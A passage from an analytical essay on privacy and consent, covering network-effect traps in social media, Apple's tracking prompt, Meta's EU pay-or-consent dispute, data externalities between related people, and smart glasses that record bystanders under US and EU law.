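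The case for an accept default may also be weaker for chats than for cookies. That case depends on most people wanting to accept, but Zou's respondents were on average willing to pay a little to keep their chats out of AI training. An AI company could test this with its own customers by showing new users equally prominent "allow" and "don't allow" buttons, then comparing the share who allow training with the share who currently leave the switch on.

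## Whether people can refuse, and whether competition offers an alternative

Even a clear consent screen is of little use to someone who would lose too much by refusing. Premise 3 of the acceptance argument is that people can refuse without such a loss, either by doing without a product or by buying from a company that collects less data. Whether they can depends on the product and on whether companies win customers by offering privacy.

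### Using a product while wishing it did not exist

A social media app is usually worth more to a user when more of her friends are on it, which economists call a network effect. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, describes a second effect, in which people who stay off the app miss more of what is going on as their friends join. Someone who would rather the app did not exist may therefore join anyway, a situation the paper calls a product market trap.

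They looked for such traps in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. They first measured how much users would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked again, after telling the students that other participants at their university would get a similar offer. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university deactivate, including themselves. As in the bidding experiments, real money gave students a reason to answer honestly.

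| For four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | must be paid $55 | must be paid $47 |
| The user leaves, and others get a similar offer | must be paid $39 | must be paid $37 |
| All participants leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first row of the table shows that the average user is $55 better off when she and her friends all use TikTok than when she alone is off it. The last row shows that she is $24 worse off when they all use it than when nobody around her has it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse for her than being on a campus without it. For Instagram the difference is $53. A student deciding whether to use the app compares using it with being the only one off it. Whether she is glad the app exists depends on how she would fare if nobody around her had it, and her use of the app provides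 no information about that.

This also changes how to read earlier estimates of what free services are worth. The median American wanted $320 to go without social media for a year, but that estimate came from offers to individuals. It therefore measures U − A, which could be large even if most people would prefer N.

There was no such trap with navigation apps. Only 5 percent of the students surveyed said they would prefer a world without them, compared with 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram. This suggests that the students were not simply hostile to technology companies.

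The evidence is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Only 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence on campus, meaning they would have paid to remove it, compared with 60 percent of TikTok users. But only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end. Students also had to imagine a group deactivation that might never happen. An earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), reports that Instagram participants put its chances at about 45 percent on average, though those who thought it more likely were keener to see the app go.

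The experiment shows that defenders of the acceptance argument cannot infer from someone's use of a network that she approves of its terms. But the experiment was not about privacy, and a student who wants TikTok gone may be thinking of the time she wastes on it.

Network effects also make it harder for a rival that offers more privacy to succeed. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people valued other social apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok at once than if they left alone. A whole group might therefore be happy on a different app, even though no member would gain by moving first.

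### Products people need

Some products that collect personal data are hard to refuse because people need them for other reasons. Switching brands may not help a driver who dislikes what her car records. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, reviewed 25 car brands in 2023 and gave all of them its privacy warning label. Nearly every smartphone runs software from Apple or Google, and people who do without a smartphone may have trouble dealing with their bank or employer, or paying for parking.

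Employers and schools usually choose the software that their employees and pupils use. An employee who rejects it risks her job, and a pupil uses whatever the school has bought. In the US, the FTC lets schools consent in place of parents when a company collects young children's data for educational purposes. Competition gives software companies a reason to please employers and schools, since they are the customers. An employer may bargain hard to protect its own documents and also want software that monitors its staff.

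In 2016, India had to decide whether companies could offer poor people free internet access on terms the companies set. The year before, Facebook had launched a service there with the mobile operator Reliance Communications. The service, later named Free Basics, let people use a selection of websites and apps, including Facebook, without paying for data. Facebook set the technical conditions for joining the selection, and the traffic passed through its servers.

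Facebook argued that some internet access was better than none and that nobody had to use Free Basics. Critics replied that people who had never been online would get a version of the internet that Facebook had chosen. In February 2016 India's telecom regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data based on its content, which ended Free Basics there. The decision addressed pricing rather than privacy, and the regulator made it out of concern that operators would shape what new users saw.

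A person who has no other way to get online will accept almost any terms. Her acceptance of Free Basics shows that it is better than nothing, but she might have chosen differently if she could have afforded ordinary access. Later that year a new operator, Jio, entered the Indian market with free and then very cheap data, and many people who might have relied on Free Basics got the whole internet instead. The regulator could not have counted on that. If data had stayed expensive, its decision to refuse a bad offer on poor people's behalf would have left some of them with no access at all.

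### Leaving an assistant that knows its user

Customers can also find it harder to leave the longer they stay. Zou notes that AI assistants accumulate conversations, saved preferences and uploaded files, which all make switching harder. Suppose the woman with the Bee finds a rival whose better privacy is worth $5 a month to her, but giving it the information Bee already has would take ten hours of her time, which she values at $20 an hour. She would need 40 months to recover the $200. Bee could therefore make its terms somewhat worse without losing her.

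So far there is little sign that this has happened on a large scale. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent used different assistants for different kinds of task. Egan and colleagues also found, in card records, that paying customers leave at a high rate. But many of those customers joined before assistants remembered much, so their behavior may not predict what people will do after five years with the same assistant.

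Portability, the ability to take one's data to another company, would reduce the problem. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, but regulators do not extend it to conclusions the company has drawn from that data. This gap may matter less than it seems for an AI assistant, because a new model can draw its own conclusions from the old conversations. Portability does much less for someone leaving a social network, because she can take her photos but her friends remain on the old network. It also reduces privacy, because two companies hold a user's conversations, including what other people said in them, until the first company deletes its copy.

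A rival also needs a way to reach customers, and competition between AI assistants on Meta's messaging app WhatsApp depends, for now, on a government order. Meta barred competing assistants from the app and later offered them access for a fee. In June 2026, ntv's *EU zwingt Meta zum Kurswechsel bei KI-Chatbots* reported that the European Commission had ordered Meta to drop the fee and treat all providers equally. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta must restore the earlier conditions for up to three years while the investigation continues.

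### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's App Tracking Transparency is probably the strongest example of a company protecting privacy without a law requiring it to. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt whose wording Apple largely controls. Previously, tracking continued unless users found the setting that limited it.

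Four years later, the average opt-in rate was just under 51 percent in France and 47 percent in Germany, according to AppsFlyer, which sells advertising measurement. A defender of the acceptance argument can point out that about half of people agreed to tracking even when an app asked them plainly. But under the old default, the other half could also be tracked, and companies could have cited their silence as acceptance.

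The wording of the prompt accounts for some of the refusals. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for its own personalized advertising. The prompt for other companies reduced agreement by 12.4 percentage points compared with Apple's own. The participants were answering a survey, so the difference on real phones could be larger or smaller.

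The University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* reports that Meta advertising campaigns aimed at purchases received an average of 36.6 percent fewer clicks after the change, and that small online shops lost revenue. Some of that revenue may have gone to other shops, in which case the economy as a whole lost less than these businesses did.

A study by Kesler, described by the marketing news site PPC Land, compared Apple's app store with Google's and found that Apple's tracking prompt led very few apps to start charging, though many should have if they needed tracking to stay free. The prompt raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000, and the share offering in-app purchases by 0.104 points. Developers did change what data they collected. Users therefore gained some control without facing many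 new charges, although the price figures don't show whether free apps became worse or showed more advertisements.

Competition authorities objected that Apple was stricter with other companies than with itself. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* quotes the German authority as saying that other companies needed two consents, one required by data protection law and one through Apple's prompt. Apple's own services, which use data from within its ecosystem, did not need the second.

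France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million. In *Targeted advertising*, it accepted the aim of the prompt but found Apple's way of pursuing it neither necessary nor proportionate. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple more than €98 million. Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law, according to PPC Land (2026). Apple rejected the accusations but promised changes that will bind it for seven years. iClarified (2026) reports that the changes apply only in Germany and that Apple has four months to make them, which puts the deadline around mid-December.

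The prompt worked because developers had to follow Apple's rules to reach iPhone users. In that respect, it resembles regulation by a private company more than competition between apps. Customers who like the prompt can reward Apple by buying its phones, but the power that let Apple restrict tracking also let it write an easier rule for itself.

### Why buyers may not reward privacy

An AI model that runs on users' devices protects them better than a prompt, because their words need not leave the device. Apple has put a small language model on its newer phones since 2024 and sends harder requests to its servers. A model small enough for a phone is usually less capable than one in a data center, so users either accept some loss of quality or wait while difficult requests go to a server. They also have trouble checking that their words stay on the device. An assistant that works in airplane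 mode can clearly run without a connection, but it could still upload a record of the conversation once the connection returns.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained why quality falls in a market where buyers can't judge it. In his example, used-car sellers know which cars are "lemons" but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on the market gets worse.

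The same can happen with privacy. Suppose a private assistant costs $2 a month more to run, because the company gives up income from data, and customers would pay $5 more for one. Both the company and its customers would gain from the sale if customers could tell which assistants were private. But suppose they can't, and only 30 percent of the assistants advertised as private really are. Customers will then pay only 0.3 × $5 = $1.50 extra, so an honest company loses 50 cents a month on each customer and either drops the protection or leaves the market. As honest companies disappear, the claim becomes worth even less, until nobody sells a private assistant, although every customer would have paid enough for one.

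Low spending on privacy may therefore mean that buyers do not believe what companies tell them. This fits the experiments in which people did pay, since the Carnegie Mellon shoppers saw a privacy rating beside each shop and the participants bidding for a label knew that it guaranteed no leak. It also helps explain why few of Zou's respondents had ever bought a more private plan, even though they said they would pay about $11 a month to avoid human review.

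A higher price is not a reliable sign of quality either, since ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans share the free plan's training default.

Sellers of good products can try to prove their quality, but the proof has to be hard to fake. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in the 2000s that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly, and the seal was most useful to sites with reason to worry about their reputation. A method like the one Bee has described, which lets outsiders check what software a server is running, could be more convincing once enough independent experts can inspect it.

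Government can punish false claims and set standard meanings for terms such as "private" without deciding how much privacy people should have. Customers can then choose between products they understand. Punishing fraud is already consistent with the acceptance argument. Setting standard meanings is a slightly larger intervention, but it should appeal to anyone who wants customers' choices to guide the market.

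### Pay or consent

Some companies offer privacy at a stated price, which avoids part of the lemons problem. Under a "pay or consent" model, a user either agrees to personalized advertising or pays for a subscription. The most important test of this model has been Meta's offer to Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union.

In November 2023, Meta gave users a choice between accepting advertising based on their personal data and paying for a version without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) describes the offer as mainly a response to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest technology platforms. The act requires Meta to get valid consent before using data from third parties for advertising, and to offer people who refuse a less personalized but equivalent service. BEUC, a federation of European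 consumer organizations, has filed complaints against Meta and is therefore a party to the dispute.

Meta relied on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court said that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta read these words as permission to charge, but its opponents said they allow a fee only where one is necessary.

In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in an opinion on such offers by large platforms that in most cases users do not consent freely if their only alternative is to pay. It urged platforms to consider a third option, free of charge, with advertising that uses little or no personal data. The EDPB did not rule out fees, but it wanted companies to assess whether a fee was appropriate and whether it left people with a genuine choice.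 It also warned against turning data protection into a feature that people have to buy. It reasoned in part that people can be harmed if they lose access to a service their social life depends on, the problem the TikTok experiment measured.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary view under the DMA that July. Meta told Fortune (2024) that its subscription "follows the direction of the highest court in Europe". In November 2024, Meta cut its subscription prices and added a free option with less personalized advertisements, some of which interrupt browsing and can't be skipped immediately.

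On April 23, 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million. The decision covers only March to November 2024, because the DMA's obligations took effect for Meta in March and users had just two options until November (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). According to Euronews (2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Meta's 2024 revenue was about €150 billion. The maximum was therefore around €15 billion, and the actual fine was about half a day's revenue.

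Meta called the decision "both incorrect and unlawful", according to Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*. In its appeal, Meta argues, among other things, that the Commission misread the 2023 judgment and ignored the views of data protection authorities (MLex, *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court*, 2025). Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, also criticizes the Commission for being willing to disregard the economic harm enforcement does to companies.

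Meta changed the screens again because it faced possible further penalties. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) welcomed Meta's promise to give users an "effective choice" between sharing all their data for fully personalized advertising and sharing less. The new screens appeared in January 2026. BEUC acknowledges some improvement but objects that users still choose between paying and seeing advertisements before they learn of the less personalized option. People who kept the personalized setting on the old screens probably find it already selected on the new ones. BEUC also argues that the interruptions make the less personalized version worse, when the law requires it to be equivalent.

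The law is still unsettled in late 2026. The EDPB is still writing guidelines on pay or consent, according to its work programme for 2026 and 2027. Germany's highest civil court has asked the EU court whether a company misleads consumers when it advertises a service as free while making money from their data. EU lawmakers are also debating changes to the consent rules as part of the Digital Omnibus package.

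### A fair price or a luxury

A user who refuses personalized advertising usually brings in less money. Suppose a company earns €7 a month from each user with personalized advertisements and €4 with advertisements chosen without the user's data. If a user refuses tracking and pays nothing, the company earns €3 a month less. On the fair pricing view, she should pay the difference, since otherwise other users or the owners will pay it. A price also lets people decide how much privacy matters to them, instead of having a regulator decide.

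But this argument supports a fee of about €3 for avoiding tracking alone. Meta's first offer removed both the tracking and the advertisements, so a person who objected only to the tracking had to pay to remove both. In the example, a company would need the full €7 to break even on such a subscription, and possibly more, because people who can afford to subscribe are often the ones advertisers most want to reach. Meta later added a free option that keeps the advertisements but uses less data, and its interruptions could be a way to recover some of the lost €3. BEUC is right that having less data does not technically require the interruptions, but lower advertising income gives Meta a commercial reason for them.

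The opposing view is that privacy should not depend on income. A subscription of €9.99 a month costs about €120 a year, and ten similarly priced services would cost about €1,200. A well-paid lawyer might hardly notice the expense, but a cleaner might have to accept tracking everywhere. If privacy is a right, as the EDPB assumes in its opinion, charging for it is objectionable even when the price matches what the company loses by not tracking the user.

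Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues report in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing* that richer, more educated and older people tend to put a higher price on their privacy. They point out that this evidence supports two opposite policies. Poorer people may be right to give privacy a lower priority because they gain more from free services and discounts, in which case strict rules mostly serve the privileged. Or they may not know what happens to their data, in which case they need more protection than a consent screen provides. A third possibility is that poorer people care just as much about privacy but have less money. Someone with €50 left at the end of the month can sensibly choose not to spend €10 of it on privacy and still resent the tracking.

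A free, less personalized option answers the luxury objection, but it moves the cost to whoever runs the service, and press publishers say they could not afford it. EPC's *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026) puts the possible loss for news sites that depend on advertising at up to 90 percent. This is a worst-case figure from publishers lobbying against the rules, but even half that loss would close some newspapers. Contentpass (2025), which sells pay or consent subscriptions to publishers, complains that the EDPB's opinion covers only large platforms and leaves everyone else uncertain.

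There is good reason to treat publishers differently from social networks, because a reader who dislikes one newspaper's terms can usually read similar news elsewhere without needing her friends to switch too. The fair pricing argument is therefore fairly strong for a newspaper but much weaker for Instagram, where the fee a user will pay partly reflects how much she would lose by being the only one to leave.

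## Costs that fall on people who never agreed

A woman who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals information about her sister. If she carries one of the BRCA gene variants that greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, her sister's chance of carrying it rises from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 2. If she wears a recorder to lunch with her sister, a company may get her sister's own words. The sister chose neither the test nor the recorder, so any harm to her contradicts premise 4 of the acceptance argument, that the costs fall on those who choose.

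### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

In economics, a "data externality" is the effect that one person's data sharing has on someone else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how this affects the price of data.

Suppose a company wants to estimate a trait of two sisters, such as how much each will spend on health care. The trait has a variance of 1 across the population, and the correlation between the sisters' traits is r, which ranges from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Each sister's data consist of her trait plus a random error with a variance of 1. Without data, the company can only guess the average, so its expected squared error is 1. The amount it learns about either sister is how much data reduce that squared error.

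If only her sister shares data, the company learns r²/2 about her. This is the squared covariance between her trait and her sister's data (r²), divided by the variance of those data (2). If both share, it learns 2/(4 − r²) about each of them. Her own decision is therefore responsible only for the difference:

2/(4 − r²) − r²/2 = (2 − r²)² / (2(4 − r²))

Suppose complete knowledge of this trait in either sister is worth $1 to the company, and that she would want $1 to allow it, with proportionally smaller sums for partial knowledge. The company makes each sister a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it pays only enough to compensate her for the loss from her own sharing. The offer doesn't cover her loss from what her sister reveals, because she can't undo that.

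| Correlation between the sisters | Learned about her if both share | Learned about her if only her sister shares | Payment to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 | $0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.41 | $0.22 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | $0.17 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the company learns more about her than if the sisters had nothing in common, but it pays her less than half as much. She loses 63 cents' worth of privacy and receives 22 cents. The company doesn't pay her for the other 41 cents because her sister's data already reveals that much about her, and her sister loses the same amount because of her data. The company can buy both women's data for 44 cents, less than the 50 cents it would have to pay either one if the other kept hers private.

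A low price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about privacy. The sisters accepted 22 cents each, but they value privacy exactly as much as two strangers who would have refused less than 50 cents.

Some of these deals do more harm than good. Suppose each sister would want $2 for complete knowledge about her that is worth only $1 to the company, so they should not trade. But at a correlation of 0.9, the company can offer each of them 44 cents for data worth 63 cents to it, and both accept. Each sister ends up 81 cents worse off, while the company makes 18 cents on each. Such deals happen as long as the sisters value their privacy at less than about 2.8 times what the information is worth to the company.

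Two people have to be very alike for the price to fall this far, but many weak resemblances can add up. If the correlation between any two people is only 0.3, the payment falls from 50 to 47 cents when one other person shares, and to 30 cents when a hundred others do.

The sisters could do better by coordinating. If each expected the other to refuse, neither would accept 22 cents, and the company would have to offer 50. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can bring about its preferred outcome, in which both accept. The sisters' position resembles that of the students who would have liked everyone to leave TikTok but did not want to leave alone.

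Coordination is harder when people value their privacy differently, because in the model anyone who values hers at less than the information is worth to the company always sells, whatever others do. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten people. In the first, each person would want 90 cents for knowledge worth $1 to the company, so trading with them creates a small gain. In the second, each person would want $5, and the correlation between members of different groups is just 0.1. The company learns almost nothing about any one member of the second group from the first group's data, but the second group's total loss is still about three times the gain from trading with the first. Closing the market for data would make these twenty people and the company better off overall.

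Competition between companies that collect data does not reliably fix this. It can raise the price people get for their data, because a person's data is worth more to a platform that similar people haven't joined. But it may also split users between two platforms when they would be better off together on one.

In theory, a tax set separately for each person could solve the problem, but the government would need to know how much everyone valued privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a trusted intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about people who refuse to share. For two sisters, the intermediary would subtract r times the refusing sister's data from the other's before passing it on. This requires the refusing sister's data, so she would still have to trust somebody with it.

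### When sharing helps other people

One person's data can also benefit others. The sister who learns about the BRCA variant can get tested and start cancer screening earlier. A driver whose phone reports a traffic jam helps the drivers behind her. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) presents a model in which one person's data can either help or harm others.

In their model, a company buys data about what people want. It shares the data with all of those people, who then make better purchases, and sells it to a seller, who then sets prices closer to what each of them will pay. Let G be the share of the variation in a product's value to a customer that a set of data explains. The effect on her of everyone else's sharing is then

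½ (G from everyone's data − G from her own) − ⅜ (G from the others' data)

The first term is what she gains by learning from other people's experience, and the second is what she loses to the seller's better-informed prices. Sharing hurts people who already know what they want and helps people who don't. Suppose a hundred people have the same taste for a new product. If each person's own impression explains half of the variation, the others' sharing costs her about 0.13 in the model's units of money. If it explains only a tenth, she gains about 0.07.

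The company pays each person ⅜ of what her data add to everyone else's, and that addition shrinks quickly as more people join. In the first case, it would pay all one hundred people together about a fiftieth of what it would pay one person on her own. The company often does not need names. Anonymous collection protects a customer from a personal price, but a seller can still learn a group's average taste and raise the price for the whole group.

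Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the data externality helps explain the privacy paradox, particularly why people give up their data for small rewards. This explanation requires people to know roughly how much a company can already infer about them. That seems doubtful, because most of the AI users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Researchers could test the idea by telling some participants how accurately other people's data predict their answers, then seeing whether those participants ask for less money for their data.

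Sharing data can also help one bystander and hurt another. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, considers a shop that tells an insurer about one of its customers. The insurer's policy is worth $3 to some people and $1 to others. The insurer charges $3 to anyone it thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of valuing the policy at $3, and $1 to everyone else.

Suppose neither Ana nor Beth has ever dealt with the shop. The insurer puts Ana's chance at 31 percent and charges her $1. One time in four, the shop reveals that a customer similar to her buys expensive goods. The insurer then raises its estimate to 37.5 percent and her price to $3, which costs her about 19 cents on average. The insurer puts Beth's chance at 35 percent and charges her $3. Three times in four, the shop's message leads the insurer to lower its estimate to just under a third and her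 price to $1, which leaves her about 49 cents better off on average.

A ban on sharing would protect Ana at Beth's expense. Sun finds that a right to consent works better than a ban or no rule, if each customer can stop the insurer from using other people's records to set her price. Ana would refuse and Beth would agree. But each would need to know what the insurer already thinks of her, and real customers usually cannot find out.

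Sun also finds that the effect disappears if insurers compete fully, because competition then holds the price at cost, whatever insurers believe about a customer. This is consistent with the findings of Acemoglu and colleagues, who studied competition among platforms for data rather than among the sellers who use it.

None of these papers measures how large the externality is for real companies. The models also don't show that people should have a veto over everything that others' data reveal about them. A doctor who sees how one patient reacts to a drug learns something about the next patient, and few people would want the next patient to be able to prevent that. There is a better case for regulating particular uses of an inference, such as raising someone's insurance premium because of her sister's DNA.

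### Devices that record whoever is nearby

The problem is more concrete when a device records people, because the company no longer has to guess about them. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's smart glasses, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*). Google has also announced smart glasses. TechRadar's *The great privacy revolt* describes earbuds from the company Nothing that record a phone call when the wearer squeezes them, and LG televisions that can record in the background.

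Smart glasses look like ordinary ones, and most reviewers mention friends who did not notice the cameras, according to *Who's Really Watching What Smartglasses See?* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Defenders of the glasses ask what is new, since phones have long had cameras, but a person usually has to hold up a phone to film a stranger. In Gizmodo's *Can Smart Glasses Ever Be Privacy Friendly?*, Thorin Klosowski, a privacy activist at the EFF, adds that companies design the glasses for all-day wear, unlike a camera strapped to a helmet.

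Software can also identify the people in the picture. In 2024, two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a search engine for faces, and public databases. Collins recounts that they found the names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses of strangers they passed, and confirmed some of the details by talking to them. The glasses could not do this when the students bought them, and the strangers' faces were searchable because photographs of them were already online. A person who avoids being photographed today can therefore still be identified from pictures that friends posted years ago.

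Meta has considered adding face recognition. The EFF quotes a 2025 internal document in which the company planned to launch it "during a dynamic political environment", when groups likely to object would be busy with other things. This suggests that Meta expected opposition, but it is not evidence that the company sold the feature.

Klosowski (2026) argues in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* that companies used to present privacy as a personal choice, but their new products affect everyone near the person who chooses. His examples include Apple's Audio Intelligence, which lets an Apple Watch record or summarize its owner's day, and Amazon's Bee. In the central passage, Klosowski objects that a bystander would have to be "an expert in consumer tech". She would need to know which devices can record, how they signal it and where the recordings go. Heer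 (2026) reproduces the passage in a post with the same title.

This is a strong objection to the acceptance argument. A defender can say that the woman with the Bee read the terms, or could have. But her sister was never offered any terms, so we can't infer from her presence at lunch whether she accepts them. At most, it may show that she would rather be recorded at lunch than not see her sister.

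But the objection does not show that recording is usually harmful. Suppose filming a birthday dinner in a restaurant is worth $1 to the wearer, and each of 30 other diners would pay 10 cents not to be in the film. Their total loss is $3, so she should not film, but she will if she considers only herself. If each diner would pay only 2 cents, the total loss is 60 cents and filming does more good than harm. Yet a rule requiring everyone's permission would probably stop it, because asking 30 strangers would spoil the dinner.

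Posner saw the same problem in asking every magazine subscriber for permission. By his reasoning, the law should then give the right to whoever probably values it more, which could be the wearer in a park but the bystanders in a changing room.

The owner of a place can sometimes decide for everyone in it whether smart glasses are allowed. A gym or restaurant that bans them may lose a few customers who want to wear them and attract others who don't want to be filmed. This is a market solution to an externality, and it needs no new law. Courts can also ban them from their own buildings. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that New York did so in all 1,240 of its courts in July 2026. But no owner can set such a rule for the street, and a host may not notice that a guest is wearing smart glasses.

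### What makers offer bystanders

Companies can point to real benefits. Glasses that describe their surroundings can help a blind person read a menu or find a door. Live captions help deaf people follow a conversation, and a transcript helps someone whose memory is failing. A ban would be a serious loss for these people. But these uses do not all require the same data. A caption can disappear once its reader has seen it, and glasses can describe a room without the company keeping a picture of everyone there.

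Some makers of smart glasses leave out the camera. The G2 glasses from Even Realities, for instance, can show captions or directions on a small display but can't film anyone. They still have microphones, so they can pick up what people nearby say.

Meta's main protection for bystanders is a light on the frame that comes on when the glasses take a photo or video. The light gives people a chance to object or walk away only if they see it and understand it. Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* notes that a web search finds hundreds of tutorials on removing the light. Constantin reports that Meta made the light harder to tamper with in July 2026. At the same time, the company was testing "super-sensing" glasses that stay on all the time. If the light on such a device is always on, strangers can no longer use it to judge when to worry.

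A bystander who sees the light also cannot tell whether the wearer will keep the video on a phone, post it, or send it to Meta, where a contractor may watch it. She would have to ask, and the EFF notes that confronting a stranger about filming can easily become awkward or hostile.

Other companies, including Bee, rely on their customers to inform people about the recording. LG, for example, asks owners of its recording televisions to notify anyone who comes into their home, to comply with wiretapping laws. This spares the manufacturer an awkward conversation and gives the job to the people who can do it most easily, since they know who is in the room. But owners have little reason to do it well. Telling guests that the television may be listening could be embarrassing, while staying silent has no consequences unless someone finds out.

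A company could design the device to rely less on the wearer's good manners. For example, a recorder could keep only its owner's voice unless someone else spoke a phrase agreeing to be included. The woman who bought a Bee to remember what she promised people might find its transcripts much less useful without their half of the conversation.

### What recording laws cover

US federal law lets a person record a conversation she is part of without telling the others, unless she does it to commit a crime or other legal wrong. Most states have a similar rule, but about a dozen, including California, generally require everyone's consent. The woman with the Bee can record her sister in New York without asking, but in California she needs permission if the conversation is confidential.

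A conversation over lunch in a crowded restaurant may not count as confidential in California, because the law excludes conversations that the speakers should expect others to overhear. Where the law does apply, the sister can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that she lost money, but she first has to discover that a recording exists.

Devices that record all day can keep recording after their owner leaves a conversation, which seldom happened with tape recorders. If a woman leaves her Bee, one of these devices, running on the table while she goes to the bathroom, she is no longer part of the conversation it records. Federal law then protects the people still talking if they can reasonably expect privacy, even in a state where she could legally have recorded them while she was taking part.

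A second difficulty is whether the company that supplies the software counts as an eavesdropper. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the transcription company Otter, sued it in California after its software recorded an online meeting he attended. He accused Otter of using such conversations to train its AI. Some judges treat a software company as a tool of the person who uses it, like the maker of a tape recorder. Others treat the company more like an outsider listening in if it could use the recording for its own purposes. If Bee's encryption works as Amazon describes, Amazon would have a good defense under the second approach, while a company that trains on its customers' transcripts would not.

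These laws mostly concern sound. In the US, filming people in public without sound is generally legal, and the Constitution protects some of it, such as recording the police at work. Voyeurism laws forbid secretly filming someone undressing or in another intimate situation. Most of what worries bystanders falls between protected recording and illegal voyeurism, such as a stranger in camera glasses filming a woman on a train and posting the video.

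The California suit against Meta, which now covers bystanders as well as owners, will test how far the law protects people in this position. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that the bystanders' claims concern both the recording and the use of recordings for AI training. Meta's defense is that its terms of service and privacy policies disclose how it handles data, according to *Smart Glasses and Privacy*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Sama, the contractor in Kenya, says in a statement relayed by Meta that it is not aware of any work in which its staff review sexual content or in which faces consistently remain unblurred.

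Sama's statement, if accurate, would help Meta against both owners and bystanders, but it conflicts with what workers told the Swedish newspapers. The disclosure defense works only against owners, because people who never bought the glasses had no reason to read the terms and could not have rejected them.

In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data, and whoever makes it needs a legal basis. The law exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption probably covers a father filming his children at the beach, but it becomes doubtful when he posts the video or a company processes it for its own purposes. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board issued an eight-page text on what the rules mean for people recorded by smart glasses, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026).

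Secretly recording someone's private speech is a crime in Germany, and the law also restricts everyday objects that conceal a microphone or camera for spying. In 2017 the German regulator used that restriction to ban Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone and a wireless connection that strangers could use.

### Whether smart glasses need their own rules

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that governments should use existing laws against misuse and pass a general federal privacy law, instead of writing rules for one kind of device. The article is from the ITIF, Castro's think tank, which Meta has helped fund. The argument still has some force, because a law about glasses would not cover a pendant or an earbud with the same camera, and legislators would have to write another law for each new product.

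A criminal case in Boston offers some support for this view. SmarterArticles reports that in August 2026 witnesses told police that a man had used camera sunglasses to film children at a spray pool on Boston Common, including some who were changing behind towels. He faces dozens of charges under existing law and has pleaded not guilty. Police seized the glasses because people at the pool noticed what he was doing and confronted him. Existing law could deal with the alleged conduct, but only once someone noticed it, and the design of the glasses makes that less likely.

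California's legislature passed a narrower rule, a bill to penalize people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered private, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (LAist, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, 2026). The bill would have punished wearers, so it would have given Meta little direct reason to change its product. A rule requiring a light that stops the camera if someone covers or removes it would put the obligation on a handful of manufacturers instead of millions of customers.

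### Cameras at the door

Home cameras also record people who did not choose them, but a fixed camera is easier to regulate than a moving one because its owner knows in advance what it will film. In 2014 the EU's highest court considered the case of František Ryneš, a Czech man who put up a camera after repeated attacks on his family's house. It covered the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. After someone broke one of his windows, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the filming.

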